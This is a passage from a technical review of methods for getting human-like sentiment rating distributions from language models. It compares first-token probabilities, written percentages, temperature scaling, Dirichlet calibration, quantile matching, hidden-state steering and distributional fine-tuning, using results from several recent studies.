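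The two methods disagreed on 66.2% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and on 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain much of this disagreement. The smallest model refused about half the questions, but the readout still assigned it an opinion, because rescaling produces a distribution even when the options hold very little probability. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written choices were much more evenly spread. A sample answer of 4 in a rating prompt could inflate the probability of a 4 in the same way.

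A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used exam questions, which have correct answers, and shuffled the options to see how much the model's answers changed. The entropy in the table measures this variation and is 0 if the model always chooses the same answer.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
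| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | .87 | .56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | .68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | .96 | .62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | .52 | .52 |

Where the mismatch was large, the written answers were more accurate and more stable. For Mistral 7B, which usually started with the option letter as instructed, the methods were about equally good. The results are therefore evidence against reading probabilities at a position where the model isn't answering, but little evidence against token probabilities in general. However, reading the second or third token instead of the first made the choices only slightly more stable for Llama 2, which always started with a space, and Gemma, which usually started with "Answer:".

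These models are now old, but newer ones still open with phrases. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) found that the first token of an answer to a maths problem is usually an opener such as "First" or "Let". Its probability has little to do with the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most likely opener had an average probability of .653 and the 20th most likely about .00001, yet the model solved 87.7% of the problems when it started with the most likely opener and 85.4% with the 20th. The tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opener, while the version without this tuning spread it more widely.

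Asking for a single digit makes an opener less likely but doesn't always prevent one. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, told GPT-4o-mini to score a research article from 1* to 4* and then stop. In one example it wrote "Score: 3*". At the first position, "Score" had a probability of .774 and "3" only .0006. Three tokens later, at the digit's position, "3" had .997 and "2" had .003. A program that read only the first token's probabilities would have missed this near-certainty.

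### Reading the probabilities where the model answers

A researcher can write the start of the model's answer for it, so that a rating is the natural next token. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, used the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On the exam questions, this raised the share of cases in which the most likely token was a valid option from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 97.0% for Qwen-2-7B. But for Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so the method needs checking for each model. Calibration in the classical sense also improved. For Llama, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from .206 to .129.

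A fixed opening helped less in a much larger comparison. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict how individual people answered political surveys in the United States and Germany. They tested eight methods, generated 32 million simulated answers, and scored the predictions with F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1 that gives every answer option equal weight. On three surveys about voting, opening with "My answer is" raised F1 by .01 to .07 compared with reading the first token, while making the model fill in a JSON field that accepted only valid options raised it by .15 to .24. On a fourth survey, with five-point attitude questions, the JSON field added a statistically insignificant .015, so the large gains may not extend to rating scales.

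Blocking every token except the digits has the same effect as rescaling their probabilities. The model has to write a digit, but the relative probabilities of the digits stay the same. If the model was about to write "Sure", those probabilities may still have little to do with the rating it would have given. The JSON field probably works better because the model has already written the field name and the rating comes next.

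The check on total probability described earlier also detects most mismatches between the token probabilities and the written answer. If a digit is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, a model that always picks the most likely token will write that digit. The written rating can then differ from that digit only if the digit isn't the rating. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article, not the chosen answer. Similarly, a "1" could start a numbered list. Letting the model write a few more tokens for a sample of texts would reveal such cases.

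### What a readout after reasoning measures

When a model reasons before rating, the probabilities at the score's position depend on what it has just written. If $r$ stands for the reasoning and $x$ for the text, the probability that the model ends up writing rating $k$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, r)$$

A single readout gives $P(k \mid x, r)$ for the one piece of reasoning $r$ that the model happened to write. To estimate $P(k \mid x)$, which is how often the model would give each rating if it started afresh each time, a researcher has to sample the reasoning several times and average the resulting rating distributions. The estimate applies to the temperature used for sampling.

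Suppose a model reasons about a review ten times. Six times it ends with a probability of .98 on a rating of 4 and .02 on a rating of 3, and four times these probabilities are swapped. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.14. Their average has .596 on 4 and .404 on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.49, so nearly all the spread comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Counting the written ratings would most likely give nearly the same result, .6 and .4. Once the reasoning leads to a number, the token probabilities add little, and precision depends on how many times the model reasons. With ten repetitions, the expected rating here has a standard error of about 0.15.

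Whether reasoning is worth the extra cost depends on the task. Ahnert and colleagues found that it did not consistently bring simulated answers closer to human ones, and that reasoning models were especially likely to produce invalid answers when the program used token probabilities. Thelwall and Yang found that GPT-4o-mini's written scores were better when it could discuss the article first, but that weighting the scores by their probabilities, without any discussion, was slightly better still. They suggest that averaging perhaps 100 scores with discussion might be the most accurate method, but did not test this because of the cost.

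### Asking for percentages

Even at the right position, token probabilities may be a poor guide to how opinions vary. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this by telling models a biased coin's probability of heads and asking them to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens "H" and "T" were often far from the stated ones. The models came much closer when they wrote out the probabilities or produced a sequence of 30 flips.

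They then had models predict how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country had answered questions about politics, values and books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The third column shows results for token probabilities adjusted with a temperature. The fourth shows results for 30 simulated answers that the model wrote in a row.

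| Model | Token probabilities | With temperature scaling | 30 written answers | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .550 | .273 | .278 | .229 |
| GPT-3.5 | .455 | .296 | .318 | .291 |
| Llama 3 70B | .495 | .469 | .328 | .244 |

Giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of .363, so the raw token probabilities were worse than a uniform guess. The written percentages, or verbalized distributions, were best for all three models, but temperature scaling removed 86% of the token probabilities' disadvantage for GPT-4 and 97% for GPT-3.5. Scaling does not change the order of the options, so the main fault in these two models was overconfidence. Scaling did little for Llama, but a high enough temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, which would have reduced Llama's distance to about .363. The temperature used for Llama was evidently too low, so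 the table understates what scaling could have achieved.

Ahnert and colleagues also found that written percentages best matched the answers of whole groups. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had adopted written percentages as their standard method for the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values.

### Percentages that differ from the model's own answers

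In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Liu and colleagues examined what these percentages describe. They asked three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, once with a single letter and once with percentages. The alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the Wasserstein distance grows. They measured entropy on prompts that named no country, on a scale from 0 if one option has all the probability to 1 if all options are equally likely.

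| Model | Alignment, tokens | Alignment, percentages | Entropy, tokens | Entropy, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | .765 | .875 | .17 | .85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .804 | .865 | .51 | .83 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | .779 | .843 | .42 | .87 |

The difference between an alignment of .765 and one of .875 is substantial, since on a five-point scale they correspond to Wasserstein distances of 0.94 and 0.50 points. It comes from the shape of the distributions. Compared with the human answers, which had an average entropy of .77, the percentages were slightly too flat and the token probabilities far too concentrated. The two methods predicted the most common human answer about equally well. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, token probabilities scored .75 to .81 and percentages .77 to .81.

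A model that knows little about a country's opinions can also score well by giving nearly equal percentages to every answer. OLMo's percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than opinion in almost any other country, with an alignment of .888, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text in training. Opinion in Mongolia is nearly evenly divided on many questions, and a uniform distribution would have scored .863. For the United States, OLMo scored .892 and a uniform distribution only .800, which is better evidence that the model knows something about opinion there.

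The largest written percentage and the most likely token pointed to different answers on 37% of the questions, which is the more serious finding for anyone who wants to know how the model behaves. A model might write that most people in a country choose B and then, when asked to answer as one of them, choose A. Liu and colleagues describe the percentages as the model's knowledge and the token probabilities as its behaviour. The two arguments for trusting written text therefore conflict, because critics reject first-token readouts for misrepresenting what the model would answer, and written percentages can misrepresent it too.

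To reconcile them, Liu and colleagues mix the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{percentages}}$$

They choose the weight $w$ to keep the mixture close to the percentages, with a penalty whenever the model's most likely token is not the top answer in the mixture. Suppose a model writes percentages of 10, 15, 35, 30 and 10 for the ratings 1 to 5, but its token probabilities are .10 for 3 and .90 for 4. With $w = .25$, the mixture puts .29 on 3 and .45 on 4. The top answer is now 4, which matches the model's most likely token, and the distribution is still broad. A weight of .06 would have been enough to change the top answer.

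Liu and colleagues tested the mixture on six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the three sets of questions that Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had used. Agreement with the model's most likely answer rose from 71.6% for the percentages alone to 95.6% for the mixture, but the total variation distance from the human answers also rose, from .288 to .338. This is a reasonable trade-off when the aim is to describe a model's behaviour without losing the breadth of human opinion, but the mixture is worse than the percentages when the aim is only to predict what people think. Its main benefit is agreement with the model's own choice, which was no more likely to be the most common human answer.

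Written percentages also depend heavily on the model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely different kinds of traveller were to choose each of 300 American airports. The most likely destinations were stable when a model repeated the task, but differed greatly between models. Between Llama models of different sizes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was .36 to .50, compared with .13 to .33 when the researchers changed details in the prompt. Getting the same percentages again is therefore no evidence that they are right. Models may agree more on a choice between five ratings, which is much simpler.

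### Percentages for 96,800 research articles

Percentages written by the model did badly when the task was to rank texts. Thelwall and Yang had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, a national assessment of research quality. They gave it only each article's title and abstract and the assessment's criteria. In one version, the model wrote a score, and the researchers weighted the possible scores by their token probabilities. In another, it wrote the percentage chance of each score from 1* to 4*, and they weighted the scores by those percentages. They ran each version five times.

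The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang used the average score of the department that had submitted each article. This weakens every correlation but should not favour any of the methods. Token weighting gave a slightly higher rank correlation than the usual approach, in which the model discusses the article and then writes a score, while percentages gave a much lower one. Token weighting was the best method in 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 contained 98% of the articles. The other 10 fields were small and mostly in the arts and humanities.

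The percentages failed because they hardly depended on the article. More than half the answers were exactly 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, which gives an expected score of 2.9. Nearly all the answers gave 1* a 10% chance, although 1* was never the most likely score. Token probabilities varied more between articles and closely matched the scores the model wrote when it repeated the task. However, across five runs on one article, the probability of a 3 ranged from .82 to .92, even when the written answer was identical.

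The study tested one small model and essentially one wording of the request for percentages. Another prompt might have produced less repetitive answers.

### Why both results can hold

Survey predictions and quality rankings are scored differently. The survey studies measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, so a model that puts .99 on one option does badly whenever people disagree. With a rank correlation, overconfidence does no harm as long as the small differences that remain put the texts in the right order. However, texts given identical percentages can't be ranked against each other.

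An invented example with two reviews shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Review A: probability of 2, 3, 4 | Review B: probability of 2, 3, 4 | Expected ratings | Average total variation from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | .20, .50, .30 | .10, .50, .40 | 3.10 and 3.30 | – |
| Written percentages | .15, .50, .35 | .15, .50, .35 | 3.20 and 3.20 | .05 |
| Token probabilities | .01, .99, .00 | .00, .99, .01 | 2.99 and 3.01 | .49 |

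The token probabilities are nearly useless for describing how people disagree, and the percentages are almost ten times closer to the human distributions. But only the token probabilities rank the reviews correctly by how positive they are.

The questions differ as well. Survey prompts are about a population, and a model may have learned from published polls how opinion divides on a topic. The articles all came with the same question and four options, which makes a stock answer more likely. The percentages for the articles also gave the chance that an article belonged to each category, not how many assessors would choose it. Neither kind of study tested the other's outcome, because the survey studies did not rank texts and the articles had no individual scores to test the distributions against.

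In sentiment rating, the model answers the same question about thousands of texts, as in the article study, but the target is often a distribution of human opinion, as in the surveys. Neither set of results can therefore show which method is better for sentiment.

### An experiment that would decide between the methods

A direct test would need several hundred reviews, including clearly positive, clearly negative, neutral and mixed ones, each rated by about 50 annotators. If half of 50 annotators chose a given rating, the standard error of that share would be seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a divided response from a nearly unanimous one. The models would have to be open-weight so that the researchers could read every logit.

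Each model would rate every review in four ways:

- with a digit as the first token, recording the rating distribution and the total probability of the five digits
- after reasoning, with the rating distributions averaged over at least 20 repetitions
- by writing the percentage of readers who would choose each rating
- by writing the percentage chance that each rating is the right one

Comparing the last two methods would show whether percentages work only when the question is about a population. The first method should also include a version with a temperature fitted on separate reviews, because otherwise overconfidence alone could determine the result.

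The researchers should then report the Wasserstein distance from the human label distribution, the rank correlation between the expected ratings and the average human ratings, and the correlation between the model's and the annotators' standard deviations. They also need a baseline that assigns every review the average human label distribution from the separate reviews. If the written percentages come no closer to the annotators than this baseline, they are a stock answer like the one for the articles. If they beat it and are broader for the reviews on which people disagree, they contain information about individual texts. Token probabilities would still be the better choice if they matched that performance after temperature scaling and ranked the reviews more accurately.

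## The view that ratings must first be calibrated on human labels

People who hold the third view treat both the expected rating and the written answer as signals on an arbitrary scale, not as measurements. A model's 4 may correspond to an annotator's 3, and a label to which the model gives a probability of .90 may be chosen by 60% of annotators. Researchers therefore have people rate some of the texts, fit a correction on most of these labels, test it on the other labels and apply it to the unlabelled texts. Some scale biases can be reduced without human labels, but only human labels show which ratings people would have given.

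Ratings can correlate highly with human ones and still need calibration. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if $\mu$ is the best possible prediction of each text's human rating, any score $a\mu + b$ with a positive $a$ reaches the same maximum Pearson correlation with the human ratings. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2.5$, a review with a predicted rating of 1 would score 3, so a very negative review would look neutral even though the correlation was still at its maximum.

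### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction fits a single temperature $T$ for the whole set of texts. In terms of the rating distribution, it is

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of .01, .02, .07, .80 and .10 to the ratings 1 to 5. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about .06, .08, .15, .52 and .18. The standard deviation rises from 0.58 to 1.05, which may be much closer to the spread of human opinion, but the expected rating falls from 3.96 to 3.69.

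The score falls because three ratings are below 4 and only one is above it. A temperature that corrects overconfidence can therefore make a set of mostly positive reviews look less positive.

Changing the temperature can even change the order of two texts. Suppose a model gives one review a probability of .98 for a rating of 4 and .005 for each of the other four ratings, and gives another review .08, .90 and .02 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Their expected ratings are 3.98 and 3.94. At a temperature of 2 they become 3.72 and 3.90, so the second review now scores higher.

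The method needs few labels because it fits only one number, the temperature. Lyu and colleagues tested it on FLASK, a set of chatbot answers with three human ratings each. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, was about .76 whether they fitted the temperature on 100 answers or on about 1,200, compared with more than .90 for the raw ratings.

### Dirichlet calibration

If a model prefers 4 where most annotators choose 5, no temperature will make 5 the likeliest rating. Dirichlet calibration can move probability from one rating to another:

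$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

Here $p$ is the model's rating distribution and $q$ the corrected one. On a five-point scale, $W$ is a table of 25 numbers that determines how each rating's probability affects the others, and $b$ contains five numbers, each of which makes one rating more or less likely. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero and $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

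Suppose the model gives 5 far too rarely, so the fit leaves $W$ neutral and sets the entry for 5 in $b$ to 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. This multiplies the probability of a 5 by eight before rescaling. The distribution from the last example becomes about .01, .01, .04, .47 and .47, and the expected rating rises from 3.96 to 4.39.

In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues compared such corrections on 14 benchmarks, most of them about chatbot answers, conversations and news summaries. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between Qwen2.5-7B's distributions and the human label distributions, which can be at most .83. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators judged whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first.

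| Benchmark | Raw | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | .772 | .622 | .209 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | .542 | .469 | .448 |
| ChaosNLI | .371 | .220 | .214 |
| Average of all 14 | .565 | .476 | .377 |

Dirichlet calibration worked best among the methods that correct only the model's output. Temperature scaling did nearly as well on ChaosNLI, which suggests that overconfidence was the main problem there. On SummEval's consistency ratings, temperature scaling left most of the error uncorrected.

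The large improvement on consistency does not prove that the corrected ratings distinguish one text from another, because about 85% of the experts' ratings were 5. With $W$ set to zero, Dirichlet calibration gives every text the same distribution regardless of the model's output, and on this benchmark that would already come close to the human labels.

### Isotonic regression and quantile matching

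Two other corrections work on the score and leave the distribution aside. Isotonic regression looks for the non-decreasing function $g$ that comes closest to the human ratings $h_i$ of the labelled texts, given their LLM scores $s_i$:

$$\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \left(h_i - g(s_i)\right)^2$$

Suppose an LLM gives ten reviews a 2, ten a 3, ten a 4 and ten a 5, and the average human ratings of these groups are 2.6, 3.4, 3.1 and 4.5. The corrected scores can't decrease as the LLM's rating rises, but the third average is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their joint average of 3.25. The corrected scores are then 2.6, 3.25, 3.25 and 4.5. They are closer to the human ratings than the LLM's were, but the reviews it rated 3 and 4 are now tied.

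Quantile matching ignores which human rating belongs to which text and aligns only the two sets of scores. A text at the 70th percentile of the LLM scores receives the human rating at the 70th percentile:

$$g(s) = F_H^{-1}\left(F_J(s)\right)$$

$F_J(s)$ is the share of LLM scores at or below $s$, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the lowest rating that has at least that share of human ratings at or below it.

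An example with ten labelled reviews shows how calibration works. Each row lists one set of scores from lowest to highest, so the scores in a column may belong to different reviews.

| | Scores | Average | Wasserstein distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 2.8 | – |
| Written LLM ratings | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| After quantile matching | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

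A fifth of the LLM ratings are 3 or lower, and a fifth of the human ratings are 1, so a 3 becomes a 1. By the same rule, a 4 becomes a 3 and a 5 stays a 5. The match is imperfect because the model used only three different ratings, which can't be turned into five. Another advantage of the model's expected ratings is that if they were different for all ten reviews, quantile matching would reproduce the distribution of human ratings exactly.

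### Seventeen corrections on five datasets

In the broadest comparison, *Quantiles, Not Points* (November 2026), Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen tested 17 corrections on the ratings of GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. Their five datasets contain chatbot answers and summaries that people had rated on five-point scales. They fitted each correction on at most 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%. Fourteen of the 17 were significantly better than the raw scores. The table shows medians for some of them, with the raw values worked out from the reported percentage improvements.

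| Correction | Average absolute error | Wasserstein distance, whole set | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .77 | .36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | .53 | .26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching of distributions | .53 | .24 | 55% |
| Linear regression | .55 | .36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | .57 | .40 | 57% |

Isotonic regression brought individual scores closer to the human ones but made the distribution of scores match the human distribution slightly less well. Any method that minimises squared error pulls uncertain scores towards the average, so the corrected scores contain too few extreme values. Quantile matching restores the extremes. It had the lowest Wasserstein distance, partly because it minimises that distance on the labelled texts, but its absolute error was also within .01 of the best method's.

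Calibration did not improve the ranking. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was .494 both before and after. Several of the methods, including isotonic regression and quantile matching, cannot reverse the order of two texts because their correction $g$ never decreases. If a model rates a sarcastic complaint above a mild compliment, these methods can bring the two scores closer together or tie them, but they cannot put the compliment first.

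The results depended more on the dataset than on the method. On BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own scoring rubric, no method came within 5% of the average error that corrections reached across the datasets. Using a single correction means assuming that a rating of 4 means the same thing throughout, which is more plausible when all the texts are rated on the same question, as in sentiment rating.

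### A matching set of scores with wrong distributions for each text

Quantile matching would reproduce the distribution of human ratings even if the LLM scores were random, so the distributions can match while the rating of every text is wrong.

Suppose annotators split evenly between 2 and 4 on every review in a set. A model puts all its probability on 2 for half of the reviews and all of it on 4 for the other half. Over the whole set, the model and the annotators both give 50% 2s and 50% 4s, so score-level calibration is perfect and quantile matching changes nothing. But on each review, the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the annotators' is a full point.

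The version of quantile matching for distributions does not solve this problem, because it moves the scale points without changing their probabilities. With the mapping from the ten reviews, a hotel review with probabilities of .10, .60 and .30 on 3, 4 and 5 would have the same probabilities on 1, 3 and 5. Its expected rating would fall from 4.2 to 3.4, and its standard deviation would double from 0.6 to 1.2 only because the scale points are further apart. A probability of .99 on one rating would also stay at .99. Per-text calibration requires a method fitted to the labels of individual texts, ideally with several labels for each.

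### Corrections that can change the ranking

To repair a wrong order, a correction needs information that the score doesn't contain. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, add measurable features of the text, such as its length. Their method, Bridge, first converts the rating distribution into a position $z_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ on a continuous line. It then predicts the human rating with an ordinal logistic regression:

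$$P(\text{human rating} \le k) = \sigma(\alpha_k - z), \qquad z = \frac{z_{\mathrm{LLM}} - \gamma^{\top} x}{\beta}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$ are the boundaries between the five ratings. $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the scale, $x$ contains the features, and $\gamma$ contains their weights. There are only five numbers to fit if no features are used. Adding features allows two texts with the same LLM rating to receive different corrected ratings.

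Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the version without features on 20 to 320 human labels for six LLM raters. It consistently gave more accurate and better calibrated probabilities than the raw ratings did. Adding features showed that all six raters scored long chatbot answers lower than people did. The features could also improve the predictions further, but most of the improvement came from the version without them. For sentiment, the relevant features might be irony or dialect, which are harder to measure than length.

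Improving the original ratings can help more than calibrating them. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade student essays in two ways. In one, it simply gave a score. In the other, it worked through a fixed checklist and cited evidence from the essay, and the researchers then combined the results with a regression and applied quantile matching. They also calibrated the simple scores with the same two steps, using 200 labelled essays. This raised the simple scores' agreement with human graders from .458 to .541, on a measure with a maximum of 1, which was a third of the way to the checklist method's .708. On summaries, however, with 100 labels, the calibrated simple scores agreed better with human ratings than the checklist scores did, at .374 compared with .339.

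### Changing the model's hidden states

The rating distribution is a summary of five numbers, and the model has computed far more about the text by the time it produces them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. Lyu and colleagues correct this list at one layer and let the remaining layers compute the ratings as usual:

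$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha V a(x)$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, usually eight, in which the correction can move the hidden state $h(x)$. For each text $x$, a small linear model uses the hidden state and the rating logits to compute how far to move in each direction, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Training adjusts $V$ and the linear model but not the LLM.

For rating scales, the training minimises the ranked probability score against each annotator's rating. Averaging over the annotators of one text gives

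$$\overline{\mathrm{RPS}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(F_P(k)-F_H(k)\right)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{4}F_H(k)\left(1-F_H(k)\right)$$

The second sum depends only on the annotators, so training can reduce the score only by bringing the model's cumulative probabilities closer to theirs. Training on individual annotations therefore fits the model to the distribution of opinion, rather than pushing it to put all its probability on the majority label.

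Across the 14 benchmarks, this method reduced the average distance to .352, compared with .377 for Dirichlet calibration, and it did better on 13 of them. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, it also raised the average Spearman correlation between expected ratings and average human ratings from .449 to .579, which no monotone correction of the scores could have done.

Part of the remaining distance of .352 comes from noise in the human labels, because most of the benchmarks had only about three ratings per text. Suppose opinion on a text is evenly divided between 4 and 5. Three annotators can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so even a model that gives exactly .50 to each rating would be at an average distance of about .21 from theirs. When Lyu and colleagues computed the correction for each text from that text's own human ratings, the distance fell to .179. Changing a single layer is therefore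 enough to produce nearly the right distributions, but it is hard to predict the change needed for texts that nobody has rated.

### Fine-tuning on the distribution of annotations

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of the LLM itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train a model to match the human label distribution $H$ with its own rating distribution $P$, using the loss

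$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_k H_k \log\frac{H_k}{P_k} - (1-\alpha)\log P_m$$

The first sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a rating that people chose. If half the annotators choose a rating to which the model gives .001, that rating alone adds 3.1 to the divergence. The second term rewards the model for giving probability to the most common human rating $m$ and keeps the training stable. A weight $\alpha$ of about .8 worked best.

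A handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of opinion. At each training step, Chen and colleagues therefore search near the observed distribution of labels for the distribution that the model fits worst, and train on that one instead.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the most common label. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on SummEval and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, each labeled by five annotators. Accuracy is the share of texts for which the model's most likely rating matched the most common human rating.

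| Training | SummEval, KL | SummEval, accuracy | SNLI, KL | SNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 22.7% | 2.08 | 83.1% |
| Most common label | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.72 | 92.6% |
| Distribution | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.31 | 93.0% |

Fine-tuning of any kind produced most of the improvement. Training on distributions hardly changed the accuracy, but it more than halved the remaining divergence on SNLI. The gain on SummEval was smaller, which may be partly due to the data. Chen and colleagues say SummEval's labels come from experts and crowd workers, but Lyu and colleagues found that the five crowd ratings were identical copies in half of the records and that their averages were practically unrelated to the experts'. If the target included the crowd ratings, the models were trained partly on noise.

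When Lyu and colleagues reimplemented this method, it had the lowest average distance of all, .338, and the highest rank correlation. It trained 10.1 million parameters, while their own trained at most 115,000.

Another kind of fine-tuning targets only the expected rating. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) penalises the squared difference between that rating and the correct score, and also trains the model to write out its reasoning first. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the Pearson correlation averaged .650 across four test sets, compared with .557 after standard fine-tuning with reasoning. But the squared error alone doesn't constrain the spread of the distribution, because very different distributions can have the same expected rating. The roughly 100,000 training scores came from GPT-4, so the method teaches a model to score like GPT-4 and doesn't replace human labels.

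### Why not train a classifier directly?

If calibration requires human labels, a researcher could instead use them to train a classifier and do without the LLM's ratings. Distributional fine-tuning nearly does this, since it starts with the LLM and trains it to predict the labels from the text. Whether training a classifier is worth the effort depends on how many labels are available.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods when the training set was small and when the training data came from a different benchmark. The table shows ranked probability scores, where lower is better.

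| Training data | Raw | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration | Hidden states | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK, 100 texts | .960 | .758 | .557 | .566 | .575 |
| SummEval coherence, 100 texts | 1.095 | .720 | .611 | .576 | .602 |
| Seven benchmarks, full training data from the same one | 1.096 | – | .489 | .473 | .450 |
| Seven benchmarks, training data from another one | 1.096 | .825 | .732 | .850 | .786 |

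With 100 texts, the last three methods perform almost equally well, and all are far better than the raw ratings. Dirichlet calibration fits 30 numbers and needs only the log-probabilities, so it also works with some commercial models. The other two need an open-weight model. They also had the advantage of several hundred more labelled texts, not shown in the table, which they used to decide when to stop training. The objection is stronger with about 1,000 texts. On a benchmark of sentences labelled for sentiment, fine-tuning was slightly worse than Dirichlet calibration with 100 texts but clearly better with 1,000.

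Other studies suggest that simple corrections need only 100 to 200 labels. In Hong and colleagues' study, agreement for the simple essay scores was .541 with either 100 or 200 labelled essays. Subasic and colleagues found that ten times as much data reduced the error of methods fitted in one step by only 4.3%. For methods that update with each new label, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same error as using all of them.

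This evidence doesn't fully answer the objection, because a researcher could also train a small classifier without using an LLM rater. Lyu and colleagues trained two such classifiers, but only on ChaosNLI, with nearly 18,000 labelled sentence pairs. They didn't compare calibration with a small classifier at 100 or 200 labels. Calibration probably works better with so few labels, because the LLM can already recognize a positive review, while a small classifier would have to learn to do so from those labels. With several thousand labels from the same kind of text, training a model directly is the better choice.

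The methods rank differently on a new kind of text. When the training data came from another benchmark, Dirichlet calibration kept about 60% of its improvement over the raw ratings, fine-tuning kept about 48%, and the hidden-state method kept about 39%. This was a hard test, since a correction learned from ratings of how engaging a conversation is might be applied to ratings of how consistent a summary is. A correction should transfer more easily from hotel reviews to restaurant reviews.

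Fitting a correction to human ratings builds in how often people gave each rating, and this can be wrong for the next topic. In one of the successful transfers, the hidden-state method did almost as well on SummEval's consistency ratings after training on fluency (.201) as after training on consistency itself (.199). Fluency and consistency are different qualities, but about 85% of the human ratings for each are 5. If the eightfold boost for 5s in the earlier example were fitted on enthusiastic product reviews, applying it to political comments would raise their scores whether or not people found them positive.

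The remedy is to have people label a small set of texts for each new topic, which Hong and colleagues also think may be necessary. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average rating of 100 randomly chosen texts has a standard error of 0.10 points. That is precise enough to show that an old correction is off by half a point, and the same 100 labels are enough to fit a new one.

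## Do sentiment distributions match those of human annotators?

LLM ratings rank texts by positivity much as average human ratings do, but they only weakly reproduce annotators' disagreement about a single text. Most of the evidence on disagreement concerns emotions or unordered sentiment categories. No study seems to have run the most relevant test yet, which is to read a 1-to-5 rating distribution from token probabilities and compare it with the ratings of many annotators per text.

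### Average ratings of words

Psychologists publish norms, which are lists of words with average human ratings. Many include valence, or how positive or negative a word feels, so they offer a simple test of a model's sentiment ratings. In 2024, Martínez and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the valence of 13,914 English words from 1 to 9. Its expected ratings correlated at .90, .93 and .87 with three sets of human norms. The human sets correlated with each other at .86 to .92, so the model agreed with people about as well as one group of people agreed with another.

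The expected rating had only a small advantage over the modal rating. For the concreteness of phrases, the expected rating had a correlation of .812 with human averages, compared with .798 for the modal rating. Martínez and colleagues found a slight advantage in all their other analyses too.

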